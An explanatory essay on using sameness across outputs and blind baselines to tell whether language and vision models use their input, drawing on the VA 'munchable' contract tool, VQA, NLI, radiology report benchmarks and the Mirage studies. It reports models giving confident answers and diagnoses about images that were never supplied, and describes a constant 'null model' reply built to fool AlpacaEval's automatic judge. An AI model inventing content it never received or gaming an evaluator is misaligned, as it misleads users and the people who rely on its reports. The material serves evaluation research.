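# Sameness across outputs as a sign that a model is ignoring its input

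## What sameness across outputs can show

When a language model summarises, classifies or extracts data from different documents, its outputs should usually differ. If many of them are the same, or nearly so, the model may not be using the documents. Checking for sameness requires only the outputs, not a list of correct answers, which makes it useful when there are too many documents for anyone to read. The results are easy to misread, though, because some outputs should repeat, and a model can ignore all of its input without ever repeating itself.

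### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 an executive order gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, part of the work fell to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia started on March 17 and had a first version of a tool by the next day. It used OpenAI language models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the model's instructions, and published its findings in June 2025. The tool had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37.4 billion in total. Some were worth only thousands of dollars. ProPublica's companion story mentions contracts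 of as little as $35,000, for which the tool's figure was nearly a thousand times too high.

The tool's script sent the model the first 10,000 characters of a contract file, roughly 2,500 words, twice. The first time, the script asked for ten items, including the vendor, a description and the total contract value, and instructed the model to write "Not found" for anything it could not find. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a repost of the investigation, gives the wording of this prompt. The second time, the script included a long list of criteria and asked whether the contract was munchable.

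ProPublica traced the wrong amounts to several causes. Sometimes the script supplied an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount in it. Sometimes the model took an irrelevant number from the page, and it could return the wrong dollar value when a contract had several. Because of the cut at 10,000 characters, the model also saw only the first few pages. Lavingia blamed a lack of time and proper tools, citing the older model that the VA already had under contract, and said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

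These causes explain why an amount might be wrong, but they explain less well why 1,100 amounts would be wrong in the same way. Outdated versions of different contracts would usually contain different amounts, and the same irrelevant number would have to appear in file after file. The published portions of the prompt do not contain the figure, so the model probably did not copy it from its instructions.

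One guess is that the repeated figure came from a size standard, which the VA explains is the largest a business can be and still count as small for federal contracting. HigherGov's *811210*, a directory entry for one federal industry code, lists a standard of $34 million in revenue for firms that repair electronic and precision equipment, including medical equipment. If many of the files printed that threshold near the top, a model extracting a dollar amount could have picked it up repeatedly. ProPublica does not make this link, and the match may be a coincidence. The model may also have found no value in many files and supplied a plausible one anyway.

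The two explanations call for different fixes. A model that copies the wrong number needs clearer instructions, or perhaps shouldn't be used for the task at all, since public databases such as USASpending already had accurate contract information. A model that invents a number needs to be kept from answering when it has found nothing, and the instruction to write "Not found" was evidently not enough. Either fault would produce the same column of identical figures, so the repetition is good evidence that something went wrong between the contract and the spreadsheet, but it does little to show where.

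There is also no reason to think that repetition revealed the tool's flaws. According to *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a source gave the reporters internal documents, the code and some of the results. The reporters then read the prompt, which they found long and ambiguous, and checked the flagged contracts for mistakes.

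The tool's explanations were also alike. ProPublica found the words "direct patient care", or a variant, in almost all of the justifications. About a third gave the reason that VA staff could do the work themselves. This sameness is easier to trace, because both ideas come from the prompt. Lavingia's criteria were to keep direct patient care and cut anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", and the model used almost the same words in its justification for cutting an internet service contract.

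In the most troubling record, the model had entered "not found" in every field and still judged the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The prompt listed maintenance of critical medical equipment among the things to keep. The verdict looks like a default output, which is what a model tends to produce when its input is missing, unreadable or unfamiliar. Unlike the $34 million entries, this record looks suspicious even without comparison to others, because it contains a verdict even though every field is marked "not found".

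How much harm the tool did is a separate question, and the answer is still unclear. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA described several rounds of it. In September 2026 the department's watchdog reported on the wider campaign of cancellations. Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, put the value of the terminated contracts at $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion the department had first reported. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, wrote that the reviews were hurried but generally met the requirements for ending a contract. The gap between those totals doesn't measure the tool's errors, since DOGE was already picking out contracts for cancellation before Lavingia arrived.

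### Grounded outputs and true outputs

Whether the tool's figures were false does not settle whether it used its input. An output is grounded if its content comes from the input the system should have used, and ungrounded if its content comes from somewhere else, such as the model's habits or the wording of the prompt. Ground truth is a trusted correct answer used to check an output. In the VA case, both grounded and ungrounded outputs could agree or disagree with ground truth.

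Suppose that one of the 1,100 contracts really was worth $34 million, but the model would have written that figure whatever the contract said. The entry would be true but ungrounded. It would pass a spot check against USASpending, which would wrongly reassure the checker about the neighboring entries. An entry can also be false even though it is grounded in the text the model received. If the script supplied an outdated version of a contract, the model could read the amount correctly and the entry would still be wrong, so improving the model's reading wouldn't fix it.

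The second example also shows why one has to say which input is meant. The model responded correctly to the text that the script sent, but the system as a whole did not respond correctly to the contract now in force. Similarly, with the cut at 10,000 characters, a model can be entirely faithful to the first few pages of a contract while the system around it is unfaithful to the contract as a whole.

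This matters more as systems grow longer. An agentic pipeline is a chain of steps in which a language model reads something, decides or writes something, and software acts on the result, often by passing it to another step. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for an agent in training. At each turn, the agent receives an observation, writes out some reasoning, takes an action and collects a reward. Everything from earlier turns then becomes part of the next turn's input. Lavingia's script was simpler, with two fixed passes and people at the end. In a longer chain, if a model invents a contract value of $34 million at one step, that value becomes input to the next. A later step that budgets carefully around it is grounded in its own input, so someone who inspected only that step would find nothing wrong.

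Ground truth is also often missing. The correct contract values were in a public database, but there was no such reference for the verdicts, because experts would differ on which services a hospital system can do without. A test that uses only the outputs therefore has some appeal.

### Two kinds of similarity

Outputs can be similar in two ways that are often confused. Cross-input sameness is similarity between outputs from different inputs, such as the same dollar value for 1,100 contracts. Within-input agreement is similarity between repeated outputs from the same input. Measuring it requires running the same document several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can produce a different summary on each run.

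High within-input agreement is often welcome. If the tool had read one contract ten times, ten identical values would have been the right result. High cross-input sameness is the suspicious kind. Information theory offers a way of keeping the two apart, and Wang and colleagues use a standard identity from it to study the reasoning of agents:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the input and Z is the output. The entropy H(Z) measures how varied the outputs are overall. H(Z|X) measures how varied they are when the input is fixed, as when a single document is run repeatedly. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much one can learn about the input from the output, which is what input dependence means here. The total variety of the outputs is the variety that comes from the inputs plus the variety that remains when the input is fixed.

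Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. Four equally likely outputs, each with probability 1/4, have an entropy of 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits.

If a system receives one of four equally likely contracts and writes a distinct output for each, H(Z) = 2 bits. Its output doesn't vary once the contract is fixed, so H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) = 2 bits, and anyone who sees the output can tell which contract it came from. For a system that always writes the same text, all three quantities are 0. A system that ignores the contract and picks at random among four stock texts also has H(Z) = 2 bits, but its outputs vary just as much when the contract is fixed, so H(Z|X) = 2 bits and I(X;Z) = 0.

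The table adds two more systems. It also gives the chance that two outputs match exactly, for repeated runs on one contract and for runs on two different contracts.

| System | Total variety, in bits | Variety within one input | Input dependence | Within-input agreement | Cross-input sameness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distinct text per contract | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| The same text for every contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
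| Random pick from four stock texts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Two phrasings per contract, picked at random | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Distinct texts for two contracts, one stock text for the other two | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 100% | 17% |

The random picker ignores the contracts as completely as the constant system does, yet its outputs have the same total variety as those of the system with one distinct text per contract. Sameness across inputs is therefore one symptom of low input dependence, but its absence doesn't show that a system is using its input. Wang and colleagues found varied outputs that depend little on the input in the written reasoning of agents, and named this pattern template collapse.

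If a system had only four stock texts, a careful reader would soon notice the repeats, but a larger stock makes repeats harder to notice. If a system chooses at random from 10,000 stock texts and runs once on each of 100 documents, there is about a 61% chance that no text will appear twice. A language model that rewords the same empty summary on every run has, in effect, a far larger stock, so a search for exact duplicates would find nothing.

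Comparing the last two columns shows that the random picker ignores its input. If a system ignores its input, two outputs from the same contract are no more alike, on average, than two outputs from different contracts. Both rates are 25% for the random picker and 100% for the constant system. If the input makes some difference, agreement within inputs exceeds sameness across them. This always holds for exact matches, because the two rates are equal only when every input leads to the same spread of outputs. An ordinary log has one output per document, so it can show only the total variety. Dividing that variety into its two parts requires running at least some documents more than once.

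The bottom row of the table is probably closest to the VA data. Few systems ignore every input. A more common failure would be a system that handles most documents properly and gives a stock answer for the rest, so that its average still looks good. In the example, input dependence is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2 and only 17% of cross-contract pairs match, even though the system gave half the contracts the stock text. A cluster of identical outputs in an otherwise varied set can therefore be more informative than any average over the set.

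How much outputs should vary for the same input depends on the task. For an agent's reasoning, Wang and colleagues consider it desirable for outputs to vary widely for the same input while also depending strongly on that input. They describe reasoning that depends on the input but varies little as faithful to the input but too deterministic. For extracting a contract value, low variety is preferable because a second run on the same contract should return the same number.

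High input dependence is limited evidence because mutual information measures only whether outputs distinguish inputs. The outputs can do this using a trivial feature, and they can be false. A system that selected a stock text using only the last digit of the file number would score the full 2 bits on four files with different last digits, although nothing in its output came from the substance of the contracts. A system that swapped the summaries of two contracts would also score 2 bits. Low input dependence is a more useful finding, provided that the task required high dependence.

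### When the inference holds

Sameness across outputs suggests that a model is ignoring its input only if the inputs differ in something the task requires the output to report. In that case, at least some of the identical outputs fail to report it. Without such a difference, identical outputs may be correct.

To state the condition precisely, let Y be the fact that the output should contain, such as the true value of the contract. If every output Z reported Y correctly, Z would have to carry at least as much information about the input X as there is variety in Y, so I(X;Z) would be at least H(Y). Four contracts with four different values have H(Y) = 2 bits, so a system whose outputs carry less information than that about the input must be getting something wrong. If all four contracts have the same value, H(Y) = 0 and a system that always gives the same output could be correct. Using this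 test requires only a reasonable idea of how much the true values vary, which is much easier to get than the values themselves.

Counting can also show that most entries in a cluster of identical outputs are wrong. If 1,100 contracts all had different values, the same entry could be right for at most one of them. Real contract values sometimes coincide, so more than one entry could be right, and an operator who knows how often values coincide can calculate how often a repeat would be a false alarm. But a collection that includes contracts of $35,000 clearly varies in value, and the tool's instructions asked for the value. The correct entries should therefore differ across contracts, which makes the repetition strong evidence that the model was ignoring its input.

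Repetition of the phrase "direct patient care" is much weaker evidence that the model ignored the contracts. Every call to the model included the same criteria, which made closeness to patient care the main ground for a decision. A conscientious human reviewer with the same list would have used the phrase constantly. Only the contract changed between calls, and outputs can legitimately share whatever they take from the unchanged prompt. The outputs should therefore be compared after the shared wording is removed. A justification that also named the equipment, the clinic and the people who use it would show some dependence on the contract, whereas one that would fit any of the contracts would not.

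The verdicts themselves can show even less. Each is either munchable or not munchable, so it carries at most one bit, and repetition across many contracts is unavoidable. More than 2,000 contracts shared a verdict simply because they were the ones the tool had flagged. Repetition might still be informative if the tool had flagged every contract it saw, but even then a reader would need independent reason to think that a fair number of them should have been kept.

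Repeated "not found" entries are different because they can be correct. If the opening pages of a thousand contracts do not state a value, the model should return "not found" for all of them. Varied dollar amounts would be alarming here, since they could not have come from the text. A monitor that counted every repeat as a fault would penalise a model for correctly reporting that the value was missing.

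Because the script sent only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, the documents may differ as the task requires while the portions that reach the model do not. According to ProPublica, the first pages of the VA contracts held only sparse summary information. If two contracts opened with the same standard clauses and diverged on page ten, the model would have received nearly the same input twice, and the same output twice would be a reasonable response. The repetition would still be a sign that the system was not using its contracts, but the fault would lie with the script, and a better model would not fix it. Checking for this requires comparing the texts the script sent, which may be quite different from the files in the archive.

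## Taking the input away: tests from 2016 to 2026

If a system needs its input, its output should get worse when the input is missing. Researchers usually test this with a blind baseline, a system that never receives the input or always gives the same output. They score it like any other system. If the blind baseline scores well, a good score is no evidence that another system has used its input.

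Researchers have long compared models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. From 2016 onwards, a series of blind baselines, which are tests with the input removed, gave reason to doubt that a model that did well on questions about photographs had looked at the photographs. The early baselines compared scores, so they needed the correct answers. Some later tests compare only outputs, so they also work where nobody has the correct answers.

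### Questions without photographs

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular dataset of about 204,000 images and 614,000 questions and found that many answers were easy to guess. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". A system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, would score 87% on them. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

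Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, without the photographs. It scored 48.2%, about four-fifths of the 60.4% scored by the winner of the 2016 challenge, which received both.

To fix this, they collected a second photograph for each question. Workers saw the question, its answer and 24 similar photographs, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A blind system gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. The answers have to vary for each question, which means that the entropy H(A|Q) must be high, where A is the answer and Q the question. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough. Even if half of all answers were "yes" and half "no", a blind system could do well by learning which answer each kind of question usually has. In the original dataset, questions beginning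 "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

The pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions (most bananas are yellow, for example), and about 9% of the new photographs had the same answer as the old ones. The balanced test was still much harder. The table gives the accuracy of systems trained on the original data.

| System | Original test | Balanced test |
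|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| Simple model with photograph | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention model with photograph | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.4% | 54.2% |

Goyal and colleagues concluded from the drop that the models had learned to exploit regularities in the questions. The size of the drop supports this, since the models that received photographs lost 6 to 7 points, about as much as the question-only model, and so seem to have relied just as heavily on guessable answers. They still outscored the question-only model, so they used some information from the photographs. When the researchers retrained the winner and the question-only model on the full balanced data, the winner's lead grew from 12 points to 16, although that training set was also about twice as large.

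*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) described such models as "stubborn" because they often kept the same answer to a question when the photograph changed. This is a clean example of sameness across inputs, since only the photograph varies. Models with attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others, repeated their answers less often.

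### Conclusions without premises

The same weakness soon turned up in text-only tasks. In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The task makes no sense without the premise, because the label describes a relation between the two sentences.

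Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. They repeated the test on ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat that baseline on six. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best reported result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%. It gained nothing on the other four datasets, so the problem lay in particular datasets rather than in the task itself.

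In the same year, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0% on SNLI with a much cruder classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The paper traced the clues to the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses, one of each kind for every premise, and had fallen into habits to save time. To contradict a premise, the workers often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose single example of an entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words most typical of entailments in the finished dataset.

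Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which their blind classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the models relied heavily on the clues. But the blind classifier got every hard question wrong by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using something more than that classifier's clues, most likely the premise.

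Hypothesis-only models are still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one as part of a method for making models rely less on such clues.

### Being able to ignore the input

A blind baseline shows that a model could do well without the input, but not that a model given the input ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to training a person on examples full of giveaways. A person who saw only half of each example would have to rely on the giveaways, but a person who saw the whole example might still learn to do the task properly.

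To find out which of these a model had learned, they chose examples that a blind or very simple model had got right and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, contradicts this hypothesis. The new premise, in which she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, entails it. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer, which was now wrong.

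RoBERTa, a language model trained on both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related dataset. A simple word-counting model that also received both sentences got only 16% of the SNLI examples right. RoBERTa had plainly learned to use the premise, but it was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

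The result doesn't carry over to every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and includes models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. It concludes that models given the full input may still rely on clues in one part of it, depending on the task and data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), an audit of language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, also holds that a successful blind baseline shows that a clue exists, but that another test is needed to find out whether a model follows it.

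A blind baseline that fails is also hard to interpret. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples in which several hypotheses say that a boy is crying. Some are entailments and some are contradictions, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. But whenever the premise contains "camera", the label is contradiction, presumably because people in photographs tend to smile. A model could learn to predict contradiction from "camera" and "crying" together without understanding either sentence. The blind baseline would not detect this shortcut, because it depends on both parts of the input.

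### Constant reports and constant replies

The simplest blind baseline gives the same output for every input. Because it ignores the input completely, its score on a test is credit that a system can earn without using the input. Radiology provides the clearest examples, because most reports on healthy patients should be alike.

Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, put together a single chest X-ray report from common sentences that describe no abnormality, and submitted it for every patient in a test set. They scored it with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure, from 0 to 1, how closely a text's wording matches a reference written by a person. The constant report scored 0.289 on BLEU and 0.357 on ROUGE-L, while the best published models scored 0.310 and 0.380. It beat two of the four published models on BLEU. Picking a random report from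 the training data scored 0.188 on BLEU, slightly above the 0.182 of one of those two models.

About 76% of the sentences in the dataset describe nothing abnormal, so a report of no abnormalities shares most of its wording with the correct one. For one patient with an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, a constant report describing the heart as normal and the lungs as clear scored 0.56 on BLEU, although two of its three sentences were false.

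Pino and colleagues also used software to check each report for 14 diseases. The constant report was 91.5% accurate because most patients do not have most of these diseases. One of the published models was 91.6% accurate. A better measure here is the AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient with a disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. The constant report scored exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. Two models that Pino and colleagues had trained on the X-rays scored 0.505 and 0.508. Access to the images had hardly helped these models detect disease, but neither the accuracy nor the word-overlap scores showed this.

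Six years later, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *RadMatch*, using a measure closer to what matters to a doctor. Their software uses a language model to split each report into separate findings, matches these with a radiologist's findings, and counts the errors serious enough to affect care. They compared 10 models for chest X-rays and 13 for CT scans with a fixed template that reported only normal findings. Some of the X-ray models did better than the template. On one large dataset, the best made 2.08 significant errors per report, against 2.53 for the template. The CT models did significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset.

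The template never claims an abnormality, so nearly all its errors are omissions. A model beats it only if it correctly reports more significant findings than it makes up. The CT models found at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Some findings counted as unsupported may be real ones that the radiologist left out. But Corbière and colleagues calculated that, on two of the datasets, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be acceptable for even the most favourable model to match the template.

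A model can lose to a blind template because it misreads the scan rather than ignores it, so the pattern of its errors is better evidence. One CT model, Merlin, reported that the womb had been removed in 84% of the studies in one dataset, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate, meaning the patient was male. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported a partly collapsed lung in 57% of the studies where the radiologist had noted one and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. A third, NV-Reason-CT, reported it in 47% and 11% of such studies, as a model that uses the scan should. This sameness can appear in a single finding even when whole reports differ. Corbière and colleagues detected it in Merlin and CT-CHAT by comparing how often each model reported the finding in patients who had it and patients who did not.

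A constant output can also win because the judge is flawed. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a language model compares a system's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model and picks the better reply each time. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Its win rate, after the benchmark's correction for length, was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

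The reply won by confusing the judge about which texts it was comparing, as Zheng and colleagues had designed it to do. When they tried constant replies that only praised themselves, the judge preferred those less than 1% of the time. The X-ray report scored well because the correct reports were similar to one another, so it would have scored well even with a perfect comparison of wording. The null model's score depended on a flaw in the judge, and anyone who compared a few of its 805 replies would have noticed that they were identical.

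### The Mirage study

By 2026 leading models could read images and write at length about them, so testers could run a blind test by leaving out the image instead of training a special model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models often answered as though the image were there. Asadi and colleagues call a confident description of an image or other input that nobody supplied a mirage, and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to something that does exist.

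To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent the questions with no image attached. GPT-5 then read each answer and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. Every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The models produced mirages less often in ordinary chat applications than through the interface that programmers use, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment eliminated most of that difference.

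The answers were detailed. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

Asadi and colleagues next gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks, with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

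Part of that comes from lucky guesses, because most of the questions were multiple choice. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly without seeing the images. That is 43.8%, against 61.5% with the images, for a mirage score of 71%. Each question has up to five options, so random guessing would get about 20%. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the share to about 57%. This is still a large part of the score, but the correction matters when comparing benchmarks, because one of the six consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing alone would give any model a mirage score above 50%.

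Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images on ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. They gave it 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from real ones. The comparison with the radiologists was uneven, since the model had been trained on the benchmark and they presumably had not practised on it. But as with the hypothesis-only models of 2018, the result mainly shows a weakness in the benchmark. The questions contain so many clues to the answers that a high score can't show that anyone has looked at an X-ray.

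Benchmark designers had often told a model that the image was missing, asked for its best guess, and removed the questions it got right. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without comment, using GPT-5.1. When they told the model that the image was missing, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one of them, the model did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subject categories and worse in 5. They infer that a model which behaves as if an image were present draws on patterns that it does not use when told to guess, but they did not examine its internal workings. Whatever the reason, a benchmark cleaned in this way may contain more questions that can be answered without the image than its designers think.

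Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by running every model without images and removing each question that any model gets right. On three benchmarks, this removed about three-quarters of the questions. Scores on the remaining questions can also help show whether a model used the images, though Asadi and colleagues do not discuss this. Every model got all of these questions wrong without the images, so a model that repeated its image-free answers would score zero. On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images, so it must often have used them. On the cleaned MicroVQA it scored 15.4%, which is below random guessing. Cleaning removes easy questions along with those answerable without images, so a low score may only mean that the remaining questions are hard. A high score is better evidence, because it is difficult to get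 without using the images.

### Varied mirages

One experiment in the study bears directly on sameness as a warning sign. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole. They told the model that there was one attachment, but attached nothing. They ran each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words.

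The diagnoses varied even though no run included an image, so the outputs had high entropy but zero dependence on the input. "Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attack, melanoma and other cancers, several of which would need urgent treatment. A monitor that checked only for repeated diagnoses might not detect that a clinic's images had stopped uploading, since a clinic expects a mixture of normal results and assorted diseases.

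Asadi and colleagues propose comparing the range of answers a system gives with and without images. They argue that if the two ranges hardly differ, the system is not basing its answers on the images. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive for systems already in use, but the method of comparison matters a great deal.

Suppose a model with no image calls a mole harmless 60% of the time and melanoma 40% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of a clinic's patients have harmless moles, 40% have melanoma, and the model diagnoses all of them correctly from their photographs. The overall proportions are then the same with and without images, even though each diagnosis depends on the photograph and carries about 0.97 bits of information about it. Anyone who compared only these proportions would wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring its input. Testers have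 to compare answers for each image separately, by running the model repeatedly on the same photograph and checking whether its answers differ from those it gives without one.

Removing the image can also make a model appear to use its input when it ignores what the image shows. A model might decline to answer when it has no image and give the same stock answer for every image it receives. Its outputs would change completely when the image was removed, but they wouldn't depend on which image it had been given. To rule this out, a tester has to give the model different images, including wrong ones, and check whether its answers change to match.

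### Judging answers when the image is there

A model that produces a mirage without an image may still use the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell whether a particular answer given with the image depended on the image at all. They point out that the answer alone cannot show this, so they compared it with the same model's answer to the same question without the image.

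They sorted the answers into three groups:

- If the two answers agreed and used much the same words, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like".
- If the model without the image said that it could not answer, they labelled the answer with the image "non-mirage-like".
- If the model produced a mirage without the image but gave a different answer with it, they labelled the case "ambiguous" and left it out of their main experiments.

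Changed answers go in the ambiguous group because the model may have read the image, or the mere presence of an image may have set off a different mirage. The other labels are uncertain too. Two answers can agree because the model guessed correctly without the image and read it correctly with it, and a model that admits an image is missing may still ignore one it receives. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a proxy for what they want to know.

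They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a label from the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. If a probe succeeds, the model's internal state contains some information about that label. At the main site they examined, simple probes reached up to 75% accuracy for one open model and 72% for another on pairs of reworded questions about the same image. Guessing would get 50%. Probes that used the difference between the model's internal state with and without the image did much better, reaching up to 97% on one set of radiology questions.

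The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the probe could have done well just by detecting refusals. The label depends partly on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and the probe received an internal state recorded over the model's whole response. The simple probes lack this advantage but still did better than a classifier that saw only the words of the answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model forms internally, but they call this a hypothesis and their evidence correlational.

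### Teaching a model to decline

Someone running a system may only need to know that the right image has arrived. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) describes a check that runs before an answer goes out. A separate model measures how well the question matches the image, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. Across 14 models, 57.3% to 75.0% of test cases led to mirages without the check. The rate was 7.5% with the check, and 5.9% to 7.2% when it was combined with other checks.

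In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues tried to train models out of ignoring the image. Ordinary training data pair each question with its proper image, so a model never learns what to do when the image is missing or wrong. They added three versions of every question: one with a blank image, one with a wrong image of the same general kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and one with an image from an unrelated field. They trained the model to decline in all three cases, after an earlier stage that taught it to match questions with the right images.

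On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model trained in four runs with different random seeds, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from an unrelated field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can recognise a blank image without using the question, and it can often distinguish a chest X-ray from a street scene just as easily. To detect that an X-ray does not show what the question is about, it has to use the details of the image.

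The outdated contracts in the VA's files were wrong inputs of this last, difficult kind. They were real contracts and looked like it, so a test with empty files would not have shown whether the tool could detect that they were outdated.

Ahmed and colleagues also retrained the model on different combinations of examples. The table shows the share of mirages for each type of image on a smaller test set. It also shows false abstentions, cases where the model failed to answer even though it had the right image.

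| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, unrelated | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four types | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The third row shows that a model can pass a test that removes the input and still fail when the input is wrong. That model never produced a mirage on a blank image, yet it answered more than 90% of the questions about wrong images as if the images were the right ones. In the second row, further training on only correct examples, which is how developers usually adapt a model to a task, made the model accept every blank image. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image still left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%.

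These rates are probably too high, because they come from an automatic judge. Ahmed and colleagues checked it against human labels and found that it caught nearly all the mirages, but only about 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages. The figure was 48% for a judge with the same wording as the one in the Mirage study. This does not mean that half the mirages reported on Phantom-0 were false alarms, because the new test included wrong images. A judge given only the answer cannot distinguish a description of the wrong image from a mirage, but this error could not occur on Phantom-0, which had no images.

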